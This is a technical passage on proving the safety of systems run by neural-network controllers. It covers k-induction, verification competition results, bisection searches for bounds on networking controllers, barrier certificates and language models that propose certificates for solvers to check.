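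If both answers are no, the system is safe forever, because the first k states of every run are safe, so the next one is safe, and so on. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction on the safety requirement. Question 1 is a bounded check. Question 2 uses a similar chain of network copies, but the chain can begin in any safe state, including states that no run reaches. Amir and colleagues have applied the method to neural controllers.

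A larger k helps when only short runs of safe states can lead to a bad state. Suppose x in the worked example could never exceed 3, and the bad states were 2.4 to 2.5. Ordinary induction fails because the safe state 2.9 steps to 2.45. But no state steps to 2.9, since the next state from [0, 3] is never above 2.5. With k = 2, the verifier finds no two consecutive safe states followed by a bad one, and the proof succeeds.

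In the original example, k-induction fails for every k. If the system starts at 3.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ, its distance to 3.5 doubles at each step, so it passes through k safe states and then reaches 4. For k = 3 the sequence is 3.5625, 3.625, 3.75, 4. A common refinement ignores sequences that repeat a state. This is enough for systems with finitely many states, but it doesn't help here because the states in the sequence are all different.

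K-induction fails here for the same reason that the backward search never ends. If k-induction succeeds, the states from which the system cannot reach a bad state within k − 1 steps form an invariant. For a system without disturbances, the answer to question 2 is no exactly when the set found by backward exploration stops growing after k − 1 rounds. With k-induction, the program therefore doesn't have to represent the sets, but it still can't finish where an exact backward search would run forever.

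Adding the fact that x is at most 3 excludes all these sequences, so the proof then succeeds with k = 1. That fact must be proved separately, and in this example proving it is enough to establish safety, because [0, 3] is already an invariant. K-induction can check whether a fact is strong enough, but it doesn't find that fact.

### What current tools can prove

The annual ARCH competition compares verification tools on neural controllers running in closed loop with the systems they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. Every requirement covers a fixed period, from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for a docking spacecraft. In the cruise-control problem, all four tools proved in under four seconds of computing time that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds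 after the car in front brakes, but their proofs don't cover what happens after that.

Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved that a quadrotor with twelve state variables, starting at a height between −0.4 and 0.4, settles between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 steps. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking each range of initial values to a hundredth of its size.

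The docking spacecraft remains unsolved. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed sets grow until they are useless. The pole on a cart is also hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement extends to ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only with the ranges of initial values cut to 40% of their original size. The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons. The tools solved and failed on essentially the same problems as in 2025.

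The competition doesn't require tools to determine whether the computed sets ever close. A tool that explores forward could do this by checking whether its newest set lies inside the earlier ones, as Bacci and colleagues do. If it does, a proof for a few hundred steps extends to all time. But the check can't succeed if rounding errors keep enlarging the sets, or if the state includes something like a car's position on an endless road.

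## How do a person and a solver share the search?

A person can choose the form of a statement and leave one number in it blank, and a program can then find the number by calling a network verifier repeatedly. Amir and colleagues' tool, whiRL 2.0, does this for neural networks that manage internet traffic and computing clusters. It finds bounds within seconds, but only on single decisions, and its search method does not work for the condition that no step leaves a set. Jacoby and colleagues' method for recurrent networks does search for inductive statements. In its simplest form, it works because each kind of failed check shows whether to raise or lower the number.

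### What the person supplies

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) describe the first version of the tool in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Its user has to define the states, the initial states, the possible steps and the property to verify. They chose controllers for computer networks because experts design the inputs by hand. These inputs are a few meaningful measurements rather than the thousands of pixels that an image network reads, so the neural networks can be small and a person can write requirements in terms of the inputs.

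The main example is Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. After each change of the sending rate, it records three numbers:

- The latency gradient measures how quickly the delay of packets is rising or falling.
- The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far, so it is at least 1.
- The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive. It is also at least 1, and it is high when the connection loses many packets.

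Aurora takes 30 inputs, which come from the ten most recent sets of measurements. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

To search for a bound with whiRL 2.0, the user also names the output behaviour of interest, marks the relevant inputs and picks one of two templates. With the first, the tool fixes the range of the inputs and searches for a bound on the output, and with the second it fixes the output and searches for a bound on the inputs. The tool uses Marabou as its verifier, but another verifier could replace it.

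The search typically starts from a requirement that the controller violates. In a talk about the tool, Amir and colleagues described the goal as finding the "2nd best" behaviour. For example, if Aurora sometimes lowers its rate when it shouldn't, an engineer will want to know by how much.

### Bisection on Aurora

When conditions are excellent, Aurora should never lower its rate. The first version of whiRL had already found violations of this requirement, so Amir and colleagues looked for a limit on the decrease. They call conditions excellent if, in all ten sets of measurements, the latency gradient is between −ε and ε, the latency ratio is between 1 and 1 + ε, and the sending ratio is exactly 1. The user chooses ε and the precision of the answer. The algorithm then keeps two numbers, L and H, and narrows the gap between them:

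1. Set L to a very large negative number and H to 0.
2. Ask the verifier whether any excellent input gives an output at or below the midpoint of L and H.
3. If the answer is SAT, move H to the midpoint. If it is UNSAT, move L there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap is smaller than the chosen precision, then return L.

The numbers in the following trace are invented for illustration. The trace assumes that Aurora's lowest output under excellent conditions is −1.3, that L starts at −8 and that the precision is 0.5.

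| Can the output be this low? | Answer | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | UNSAT | −4 | 0 |
| −2 | UNSAT | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | SAT | −2 | −1 |
| −1.5 | UNSAT | −1.5 | −1 |
| −1.25 | SAT | −1.5 | −1.25 |

The algorithm returns −1.5, which proves that the output is always above −1.5 under excellent conditions. Each call halves the gap, so ten more calls would make the answer about a thousand times more precise.

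The second algorithm deals with poor conditions, where delays are short but many packets are lost, as happens on links with little room to store waiting packets. Aurora should lower its rate whenever all ten sending ratios are at least 2, but it doesn't always do so. The user therefore chooses an upper limit P, and the algorithm searches for a lower limit a such that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten ratios lie between a and P. It bisects on a, checking at each step whether any input in the range can produce an output of zero or more, and stops when it has located a to within 1.

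Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, later found that this limit is 50.11 for Aurora with P = 100 and ε = 0.01. With the same settings, the second algorithm would start from 1 and 100 and get UNSAT for a = 50.5. It would then get SAT for 25.75, 38.1, 44.3, 47.4, 49.0 and 49.7, and return 50.5 after seven calls.

Amir and colleagues report that each search takes a few seconds. As published, however, each algorithm leaves one starting value unchecked. If Aurora's output could fall below the initial L, every query in the first algorithm would return SAT, and the algorithm would return the initial L as an unproved bound. The second algorithm would likewise return P without proof if Aurora failed to lower its rate even when all ten ratios equal P. One extra query prevents this, and Yang and colleagues' version of the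 search checks both ends before it starts.

### Why bisection works here

Bisection needs a single point where the answer changes. Aurora's queries have one because the ranges are nested. Any counterexample with sending ratios between 60 and 100 is also a counterexample for the range from 50 to 100, so shrinking the range can change the answer only from SAT to UNSAT. The same applies to the output, because an output below −2 is also below −1. This holds for every network, however irregularly its output varies with its inputs.

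When a query's ranges are not nested, the verifier's answer can change more than once. Yang and colleagues tested this by stepping finely through the possible values and counting breakpoints, where the answer changes. For sending ratios between a and 100, they found one breakpoint, as expected. In another test, they moved a narrow window of inputs along a scale and asked whether the output stayed close to a given value. It did in a central zone but not on either side. A bisection starting from the two ends would get the same answer at both, with no sign that the answer changes between them.

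### What the bounds revealed

Amir and colleagues also trained several new versions of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original. The second algorithm showed that these networks had learned different rules. Some depended on the proportion between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and failed to lower their rate only if the highest was at least twice the lowest. Others depended on the absolute values, and always lowered their rate if all the ratios were below some limit M, but not if the range extended slightly beyond M.

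Suppose M is 20. Both kinds of network lower their rate when the ratios lie between 3 and 5. When the ratios lie between 30 and 50, the first kind still lowers its rate, but the second may not. The training reward did not reflect this difference. The limit of 50.11 that Yang and colleagues found for the original Aurora is almost exactly half of 100, which fits the first pattern.

A bound can also show that a violation occurs across a whole class of inputs, not just in isolated cases. DeepRM is a network that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. At each step it either starts one of five queued jobs or waits. It should wait if no resources are free, but Eliyahu and colleagues had found counterexamples. Amir and colleagues then let the inputs for resource use take any value and asked about queues of identical jobs. Within seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that DeepRM always gives the second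 job in such a queue a higher probability than waiting. Waiting is therefore never its most probable choice with these queues, even when every processor is busy. Nested ranges help here too, because a proof for all levels of resource use covers each particular level. The person contributed the suspicion that resource use made no difference.

The tool is much slower when a requirement concerns several decisions in a row. Amir and colleagues used k-induction to check two such requirements for Aurora, and report proofs of both:

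- If excellent conditions persist, Aurora eventually raises its rate. This took a few seconds with k = 2.
- If poor conditions persist, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. This took about 4.5 hours with k = 5.

Five copies of Aurora have 240 hidden neurons, so the number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons grows from 2⁴⁸ to 2²⁴⁰.

The 4.5-hour proof was wrong. Yang and colleagues checked the same requirement and found that Aurora violates it. They traced the error to how the query expressed the requirement, and report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. Their comparison also lists the first requirement as false with both tools, which contradicts the result Amir and colleagues report for k = 2. Both tools support a weaker statement, that Aurora doesn't keep its rate unchanged forever when conditions stay excellent.

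These errors show that when the work is divided this way, a sound verifier can still prove the wrong thing, because it cannot check whether a query expresses what the person meant. Even a correctly written query may cover less than its description suggests. For example, Amir and colleagues proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video, does not choose the highest resolution after a series of slow downloads. But the query covers only cases in which the last eight downloads all took the same time, and it tests times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1.

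### Are these bounds invariants?

Amir and colleagues call the bounds invariants, but for Aurora, dividing the states into S₁ and S₂ is trivial. A congestion controller should recover from any situation, so they count every state as initial. S₁ has to include every initial state, which leaves S₂ empty. No step can leave the set of all states, so that set is an invariant unless it contains a bad state, in which case no invariant exists.

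The results are therefore bounds on single decisions. They hold at every moment of every run because they are true in every state. But their proofs never use the steps between states, so they can't show where a series of decisions leads. Zhou and Tripakis point out that whiRL 2.0 can check a weaker condition instead of inductiveness because of special features of these networking systems.

A more informative invariant would require a smaller set of initial states and a better model of the plant. At each step, 27 of Aurora's 30 inputs are old measurements shifted by one place. The other three are new, and an invariant that depends on Aurora's actions would need a rule for how those three respond to the sending rate.

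### Bisection and the step condition

The small system from earlier sections, whose runs start in [0, 1] and must stay below 4, shows why bisection doesn't extend to inductiveness. Suppose a person proposes the template [0, c] and lets the program choose c. The program uses the verifier to check whether any state in [0, c] has a next state above c.

The solver returns SAT when c is 1.5, because the system steps from 1.5 to 1.75, and also when c is 3.6, because the system steps from 3.6 to 3.7. But [0, c] is an invariant only for c from 2 to 3.5, so c has to increase in the first case and decrease in the second. A program that started at 1.5 and always lowered c after a failure would move away from every solution.

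The ranges of starting states are still nested, but c now appears twice in the query. Raising c adds starting states, which makes it easier to find a step that leaves the set, but it also moves the set's border outward, which makes such a step harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the system.

The verifier returns only a single step as a counterexample, which isn't enough to tell whether to enlarge the candidate invariant or shrink it. Information about whole runs would settle this. The state 1.5 is reachable, because the system steps to it from 1, so every invariant has to contain both 1.5 and 1.75. The state 3.6 leads to a bad state within three steps, so no invariant can contain it.

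Bisection becomes useful again once someone has found one invariant. If a person supplies c = 3, which passes, and c = 1 has already failed, the program can repeatedly halve the interval between them to approach the smallest invariant of this form, [0, 2].

### Invariants for recurrent networks

Jacoby and colleagues search for inductive statements about recurrent networks, which keep numbers in memory from one input to the next. Their method replaces each memory value with an ordinary input and adds one more input for the time t. The result is a feed-forward network that represents a single moment of the computation, and it has about the same size however many steps the requirement covers. A template limits each memory value m:

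α₁·(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α₂·(t − 1)

For given values of α₁ and α₂, the verifier answers two queries:

1. Can a memory value that is within its bounds at one step be outside them at the next?
2. Can memory values within their bounds produce a forbidden output?

If both answers are UNSAT, the requirement holds at every step up to the chosen time limit. If the second answer is SAT, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may allow memory values that never occur.

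In the example from the second section, the network adds an input between −3 and 3 to its single memory value at each step, and its output must not reach 16 within five steps. Only the upper bound matters, so call its coefficient α. The next memory value is at most α(t − 1) + 3, which is within the next bound, αt, exactly when α is at least 3. The largest output that the bound allows at step five is 4α + 3, which is below 16 when α is less than 3.25. A bisection that starts from 0 and 8 finds a suitable value in three rounds:

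| α | Does each step preserve the bound? | Largest output allowed at step five | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 19 | lowers α |
| 2 | no | not checked | raises α |
| 3 | yes | 15 | reports a proof |

The bound is too tight if the first query fails and too loose if the second fails, so the program can use the failed query to choose which way to move the bound. It can't do this with the template [0, c], because the same query fails whether c is too small or too large. Raising α always helps with the first query in this example, because the bound rises by α at each step while the memory value can rise by at most 3.

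This simple rule breaks down when several memory values affect one another. Consider a variant of an example from the paper, with two memory values a and b that run for three steps:

a′ = ReLU(a + b − x)

b′ = ReLU(b − a + x)

The input x is again between −3 and 3. The bound a ≤ 8(t − 1) would work if b were always zero, but b can become positive, so the program has to loosen the bound on b to b ≤ 3(t − 1). At the third step, a′ can then be as large as 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, above its limit of 24. The program therefore has to loosen the bound on a as well, to at least 9(t − 1), even though the original bound had passed its own check.

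Jacoby and colleagues therefore use mixed-integer linear programming to choose all the coefficients of a layer together. The solver either finds bounds that work or determines that none of this form exist, and it can search for the tightest ones. If these are still too loose to prove the requirement, the program requires slightly tighter bounds and tries again. The drawback is that the solver has to handle every time step, although only for one layer at a time.

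They tested the method on six networks that identify speakers, each with about 220 neurons. For 25 randomly chosen inputs, held constant over time, they asked whether changing each number in the input by at most 0.01 at every step could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. Testing each network and input at every length from 2 to 20 steps gave 2,850 queries. The program proved this impossible for 1,919 queries (67%), and the rest were inconclusive. The median time was 5.39 seconds, and the slowest query took more than an hour and a half.

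On a smaller network, the method took 2.5 seconds for a query with 180 steps. An earlier tool that chains together one copy of the network per step had not finished after 24 hours.

The success rate depends strongly on the number of memory values. Each entry below is the number of inputs, out of 25, for which the program found a proof.

| Memory values | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
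| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 in each of two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 in one layer, 2 in the next | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 in each of two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the shape of the template. Its bounds widen with every step, while the real memory values usually don't grow much. This would also limit the template's use for a controller that runs forever, because an upper bound that keeps rising eventually passes any fixed safety limit. A proof for unlimited time would need bounds that level off.

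### What later tools have automated

Yang and colleagues turned the search for bounds into a general tool called Reinfier. The user writes a requirement as a short script with a variable in place of a number, and Reinfier finds the breakpoints. If there are several variables, it steps through the values of all but one and bisects on the last. It also uses counterexamples to shorten the search. Suppose the verifier refutes the range from 25 to 100 with an input whose lowest sending ratio is 40. Every range that starts between 25 and 40 and ends at 100 contains the same counterexample, so the search can continue from 40. The team designed the script language because they considered existing ways of writing queries hard to use, and they cite the error in the Aurora proof as evidence that concise, intuitive syntax matters.

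They also feed the bounds back into training. If a network's output should be positive but the program can only prove it is above −5, the gap of 5 helps set the penalty for violations in the next round. On six standard control tasks, all seven networks trained this way met their requirements, compared with three of seven after ordinary training. Three of the six requirements concern single decisions, such as not accelerating left when a car is moving right at high speed at the bottom of a valley.

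Proposing a whole candidate invariant has been harder to automate. Zhou and Tripakis's program constructs the intermediate statement that connects the network to the plant, but they left generating candidates to future work. More recent projects use language models for this task. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model for a complete invariant works badly, because one missing fact invalidates the whole proposal. The method therefore uses IC3, an algorithm that builds an invariant by ruling out one troublesome state at a time, and asks the model only for a fact that excludes the current state. In every case the method solved, a separate proof confirmed that the invariant holds for any number of participants. These protocols are for groups of computers and contain no neural controllers.

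*LLM2Cert* (2026) applies language models to control problems and checks their proposals with an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean. In one problem, six state variables must all stay between −1 and 1. The model has to find a set within these limits that contains every state at most 0.5 from the origin and that suitable control actions can keep the system inside. Another problem concerns a ten-variable Hopfield network, a type of recurrent network, with a feedback controller. The checker rejects wrong proposals from the model, but it would not catch a requirement that a person had written incorrectly.

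## Can an invariant be learned from examples?

A program can learn a candidate invariant by fitting a function to sampled states, but a verifier then has to prove that the candidate is an invariant. Researchers have found invariants this way for hundreds of small systems, but only a few dozen of these had a neural controller.

### Barrier certificates

The program usually fits a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves in steps, B has to meet three conditions:

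- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state x, and
- no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to a state with B > 0.

The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant. In the worked example, x′ is 1 + 0.5x when x ≤ 3 and 2x − 3.5 when x > 3. Runs start in [0, 1], and the bad states are x ≥ 4. The function B(x) = x − 3 meets all three conditions and gives the invariant [0, 3].

Many papers replace the third condition with a stricter one, that B must not increase at any step. B(x) = x − 3 breaks this rule at x = 0, because the system steps from 0 to 1 and B rises from −3 to −2. The step is harmless because both values are below zero.

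No polynomial satisfies the stricter rule in this example. A polynomial that is positive on all bad states but not on the initial ones has to grow without limit as x grows. Above 3.5 every step leads to a larger x, so once x is large enough, the polynomial increases from one step to the next. Other functions satisfy the rule, such as one that is −1 up to x = 3, rises to 1 at x = 3.5 and stays there. Every invariant has a function that satisfies the rule, because a function that is −1 inside the invariant and 1 outside never increases from one step to the next. But a search for B is limited to a particular family of functions, such as polynomials of degree four, and within that family the stricter rule can exclude an invariant that the original condition would accept.

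The stricter rule is popular because it makes the search for B easier. The inequality B(x′) − B(x) ≤ 0 is linear in B's unknown coefficients, so if two functions satisfy it, so does their average. Optimisation programs handle such constraints efficiently. The original condition lacks this property because B appears in both its "if" part and its "then" part.

There is a compromise, which requires that

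B(x′) ≤ λ(x)·B(x)

for some function λ that is never negative. If B(x) is at most zero, the right-hand side is too, and so is B(x′). In the worked example, B(x) = x − 3 passes with λ(x) = x/2. The right-hand side exceeds the left by ½(x − 2)² for x up to 3, and by ½(x − 3.5)² + 0.375 above that. Squares are never negative, so the inequality is true for every state. Sum-of-squares programs automate this kind of proof for polynomials.

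Finding B and λ together is difficult because the condition multiplies them. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) describes the same problem for systems that move continuously. The joint search is NP-hard, but once B is fixed, solvers handle the search for λ well.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the stricter rule in another way, by letting B rise slightly at single steps as long as it is no higher after k steps than at the start. Monotonicity can instead simplify the check. In the worked example, a larger state never leads to a smaller next state, so testing the two ends of [0, 3] is enough.

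Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, credit barrier certificates to a 2004 paper by Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. When a system moves continuously, B cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so the third condition only requires B to be decreasing at the border, where B is zero. Suppose x in the worked example drifted at the rate N(x) instead of jumping by N(x). B(x) = x − 3 is zero only at 3, where N(x) is −0.5, so x is falling there and cannot leave [0, 3]. Checking the border is not enough for a system that moves in steps, because a step can jump over it.

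### Guess, check and refit

A learner cannot test these conditions at every state, so it tests them at samples. Wooding and her co-authors' paper describes the usual loop, in which B is itself a neural network:

1. Sample some states and compute where the system goes from each.
2. Train B until it meets the conditions on the samples.
3. Use a verifier to check whether B meets them at every state.
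4. If it doesn't, add the verifier's counterexamples to the samples and return to step 2.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly B violates the conditions. For example, each sampled initial state s contributes ReLU(B(s) + η), which is zero once B(s) is at or below −η. The small margin η makes this slightly stricter than the condition, so B is more likely to meet the condition between the samples too. Bad states and steps contribute similar terms.

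The worked example shows how counterexamples guide the learner. Suppose B(x) = x − c and the learner always tries the largest c, to one decimal place, that fits its samples. Since 4 is bad, it starts with c = 3.9.

| c | Counterexample | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.9 → 4.3 | c is below 3.9, because 4.3 is bad |
| 3.8 | 3.8 → 4.1 | c is below 3.8, because 4.1 is bad |
| 3.7 | 3.7 → 3.9 | c is below 3.7 or at least 3.9 |
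| 3.6 | 3.6 → 3.7 | c is below 3.6 or at least 3.7 |
| 3.5 | none | [0, 3.5] is an invariant |

Either of the last two counterexamples, taken alone, could mean that the set should grow or shrink. This ambiguity made bisection fail on the step condition. The learner can resolve the ambiguity because it keeps all its samples, and the earlier ones have already excluded the larger values of c.

Without rounding to one decimal place, this learner might never finish. Whenever c is above 3.5, every counterexample lies in the upper half of the interval from 3.5 to c. If the learner moves c to just below the counterexample, it covers at most about half the remaining distance, so c can keep approaching 3.5 without ever reaching it. A less greedy learner could put c halfway between the largest initial state and the smallest bad one. It would start with c at 2.5 and finish after one check.

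No learner can avoid this problem for every system, because no algorithm finds an invariant for every safe system. Wooding and colleagues point out that training can also stall before the loss reaches zero. In practice, the loop runs until it finds a proof or someone stops it.

The learner's mistakes only waste time, because a wrong candidate fails the check. Soundness therefore depends only on the verifier, and some verifiers are stricter than others. *LLM2Cert* reports a recheck of certificates that earlier tools had accepted for 19 systems, many of them Lyapunov functions for stability rather than barrier certificates. The certificates for only 11 systems passed when the conditions had to hold exactly. The earlier tools' standards allowed, for example, leaving out a small region around the target state or accepting a solver's approximate answer.

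### A simple program as a stand-in for the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) described an early application to neural controllers in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the network verifiers of the time could not handle a controller that runs forever in a plant with complex dynamics. So instead of verifying the network, they trained a much simpler program to imitate it and looked for an invariant of the system controlled by that program.

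One of their examples is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. Its state consists of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The angle starts within 20 degrees of upright, and a state is bad if the angle reaches 90 degrees (the velocity has limits with the same numbers). The program computes its action as θ₁η + θ₂ω, so the search only has to find two numbers. It starts with both at zero, simulates the program, and tries small random changes. It favours changes that bring the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for reaching a bad state. The result was

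action = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

which pushes the pendulum left when it leans right and is moving right. A constraint solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate that never increases. If it cannot find one, a counterexample guides the search for another program.

One program's invariant may not cover every initial state. In an oscillator example, the first program's invariant covered only part of the initial set, and a second program's invariant covered the rest. The combined controller can use the first program inside the first invariant and the second program in the remaining states of the second invariant. Each step then ends in the invariant of the program used, so no step leaves the union of the two invariants.

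The proof applies to the simple program, and the network may act differently. Zhu and his co-authors therefore use the invariant as a shield, a safety filter of the kind described earlier. If the network's action would lead outside the invariant, the program's action replaces it. The shielded system therefore never leaves the invariant, even if the network alone would be unsafe. In simulations of the pendulum, the program never had to intervene. Zhu and his co-authors report that shielding typically added no more than a few percent to the running time across the applications they tested.

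### Training on whole sets

The usual loop computes the loss from sampled states, so a loss of zero proves nothing about the states between the samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss from whole sets of states instead. A loss of zero is then a proof, and the method needs no separate verifier.

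The method is for systems that move continuously. In each round of training, it computes three kinds of bounds:

- a lower bound on B over the bad states, which should be positive,
- an upper bound on B over the initial states, which should be at most zero, and
- an upper bound on B's rate of change along the border, which should be negative.

Any bound on the wrong side of zero adds to the loss. Like the bounds that network verifiers compute, these can be too wide but never too narrow, so B meets all three conditions once the loss is zero.

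The continuous version of the worked example, in which x changes at the rate N(x), illustrates this. Let B(x) = x − c. The lower bound over the bad states is 4 − c, which is positive for every c in the table, so only the other two bounds matter. The table omits a small margin that the method adds to keep the inequalities strict.

| c | Upper bound on B over [0, 1] | Rate of change at the border | Loss |
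|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Raising c reduces the loss, so training moves c upwards until it reaches zero.

In this example the border is a single point. With more variables it is a curved surface, and it moves whenever training changes B, so the program has to locate it again in every round. The program divides the state space into pieces, discards those where its bounds rule out B being zero, and divides the rest again. Each piece is a zonotope, the set of points that can be reached from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of a list of directions. For every remaining piece, the program bounds the slope of B and the motion of the plant, then combines the two to bound B's rate of change.

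The tests covered 13 systems with two to nine state variables. Set-based training started from ten random networks for each system, and all 130 runs succeeded, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop of learner and verifier, succeeded in every run on ten systems. On an eight-variable system, it succeeded in eight of ten runs and took 47.7 seconds on average, while set-based training took 1.0 second. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19. Two other tools, SynNBC and PRoTECT, solved five and six systems respectively, partly because they only accept polynomial dynamics.

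Kranzlmüller and colleagues show in a separate experiment that the perfect score depends on choosing a suitable network and settings for each system. On a four-variable linear system, a network with a single linear layer always succeeded, but the deepest network succeeded in only 30–50% of runs. On a system with an exponential term, the single-layer network never succeeded, while the deepest reached 90% with the best settings. Ordinary equations describe all 13 systems, so the only neural network is B. A neural controller would add another approximation to the bounds on the plant's motion.

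### Changing coordinates around a fixed controller

Song and colleagues worked on systems with neural controllers. In their setting, a manufacturer submits a finished controller for certification, so the search for an invariant must not change the controller. Their method instead changes the coordinates so that a box can be invariant.

A simple system shows why this can help. Suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees about the origin and brings it 10% closer. Every disc around the origin is invariant, but no rectangle with sides along the axes is, because the rotation moves its corners outside. If a transformation stretches the disc into a square, that square is invariant in the new coordinates.

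The transformation has to be reversible, so Song and his co-authors use an invertible neural network, which computes both a function T and its inverse T⁻¹. A step in the new coordinates converts the point z back to the original state, applies the controller and the plant, and converts the result again:

z′ = T(f(T⁻¹(z)))

Here f is the step in the original coordinates. If no step leaves the box in the new coordinates, then no step leaves the corresponding set in the original ones. If x is in that set, then T(x) is in the box, so T(f(x)) is too, which means f(x) is in the original set. The corresponding barrier certificate B(x) is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of T(x), minus 1.

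The box stays fixed, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, while training adjusts T. For the pendulum and the pole on a cart, each round uses 4,096 random points inside the box and 4,096 on its boundary. It also uses 2,048 points that a gradient search has moved towards the worst violations it can find, and up to 2,048 difficult boundary points from earlier rounds. The program follows each point for three steps and adds a penalty if it leaves a slightly smaller box. Another term keeps the centre of the invariant near a point that experts chose.

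The verifier α,β-CROWN runs only once, after training. If it cannot prove the box invariant, the procedure reports failure and does not use the counterexample to refit. The difficult examples instead come from the gradient search, which proves nothing but is fast enough to run in every round.

The procedure succeeded with all 45 controllers, while the baseline failed with every one. This comparison is weak evidence of how hard the task is, because the baseline came from a method designed to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. With the controller frozen, the method could adjust only one of the two. Song and colleagues chose this baseline because they knew of no earlier method for the same problem.

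The size of an invariant matters because the proof only covers runs that start inside it. The experts had specified a preferred range for each variable, and together these ranges form a box. The table compares the volume of this box (or area, for the pendulum) with that of the invariants.

| System | State variables | Controllers | Median size of the invariant | Size of the preferred box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
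| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1.307 | 1.8 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 20 | 0.346 | 0.896 |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 5 | 0.012 | 51.2 |

For the aircraft, the invariant has only about 0.02% of the preferred volume. Its width along each axis is between 16% and 135% of the preferred width, but it fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box that contains it, so it must be a thin set that lies at an angle to the axes. An aircraft whose speed and tilt are each within the permitted range could still easily be outside the invariant.

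These tests also did not specify any initial or bad states. Their proofs show that the system stays in a set, but a safety proof would also have to show that the set contains the initial states and no bad ones. The proofs apply to a model that moves in discrete steps, so a proof for a real aircraft would have to account for its motion between steps.

### Language models as the source of candidates

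The learner does not have to be a network trained for one system. A language model can read the equations and write down a formula for B. Three projects have tested this on collections of systems:

| Project | Systems | Proved | Checker | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | 100, with 1–8 variables | 90 | SMT solvers | formulas written by the model, for 68 systems |
| Ren and Zhao | 1,000 computer-generated, with 2–5 variables | 61% | sum-of-squares solver | none |
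| *LLM2Cert* | 105, of which 54 are about safety | 81, of which 45 are about safety | SMT solvers and Lean | formulas written by the model, where a system needs one |

In the first project, the program finds a similar system it has already solved and shows it to the language model as an example. The model proposes a barrier certificate, along with a controller if the system needs one. The program tests the proposal on 5,000 sampled states, which catches most errors with little computation, and then checks it with an SMT solver. If the proposal fails, the program sends the violated conditions and counterexamples back to the model. The model can make up to five fresh attempts, each with up to four revisions.

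With a single prompt and no feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. The full procedure raised these numbers to 90 and 46. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 came from the first attempt without revisions, which Taheri and colleagues attribute largely to the solved examples. The ten systems Claude did not solve have highly complex nonlinear dynamics, and some combine trigonometric and exponential terms. These tests date from 2025, and much stronger language models have since appeared.

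Some of the problems are very easy. One of them simplifies to a rule that replaces the point (x₁, x₂) with (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). Each step brings the point a hundred times closer to the origin, so a circle that separates the initial states from the bad ones is enough. The model's answer was

B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5.

The sum of squares is at most 0.4625 for the initial states and at least 0.5625 for the bad ones. In another problem, the controller can push each of the four state variables directly, with no limit on force. The model cancelled most of a troublesome sine term and steered all four variables towards zero.

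*LLM2Cert* kept only 32 of these 100 systems for its own collection. It excluded 54 because feedback could cancel the nonlinear terms or because the extra variables added no real difficulty, and most of the other 14 because they closely resembled systems it had kept. Such similarities may have made the solved examples more useful than they would be for an unfamiliar system.

Ren and Zhao fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write a certificate in a single pass. This requires many solved examples, which they generated backwards. They first chose a random polynomial B and then constructed a system for which it is a certificate:

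f = −∇B + S·∇B

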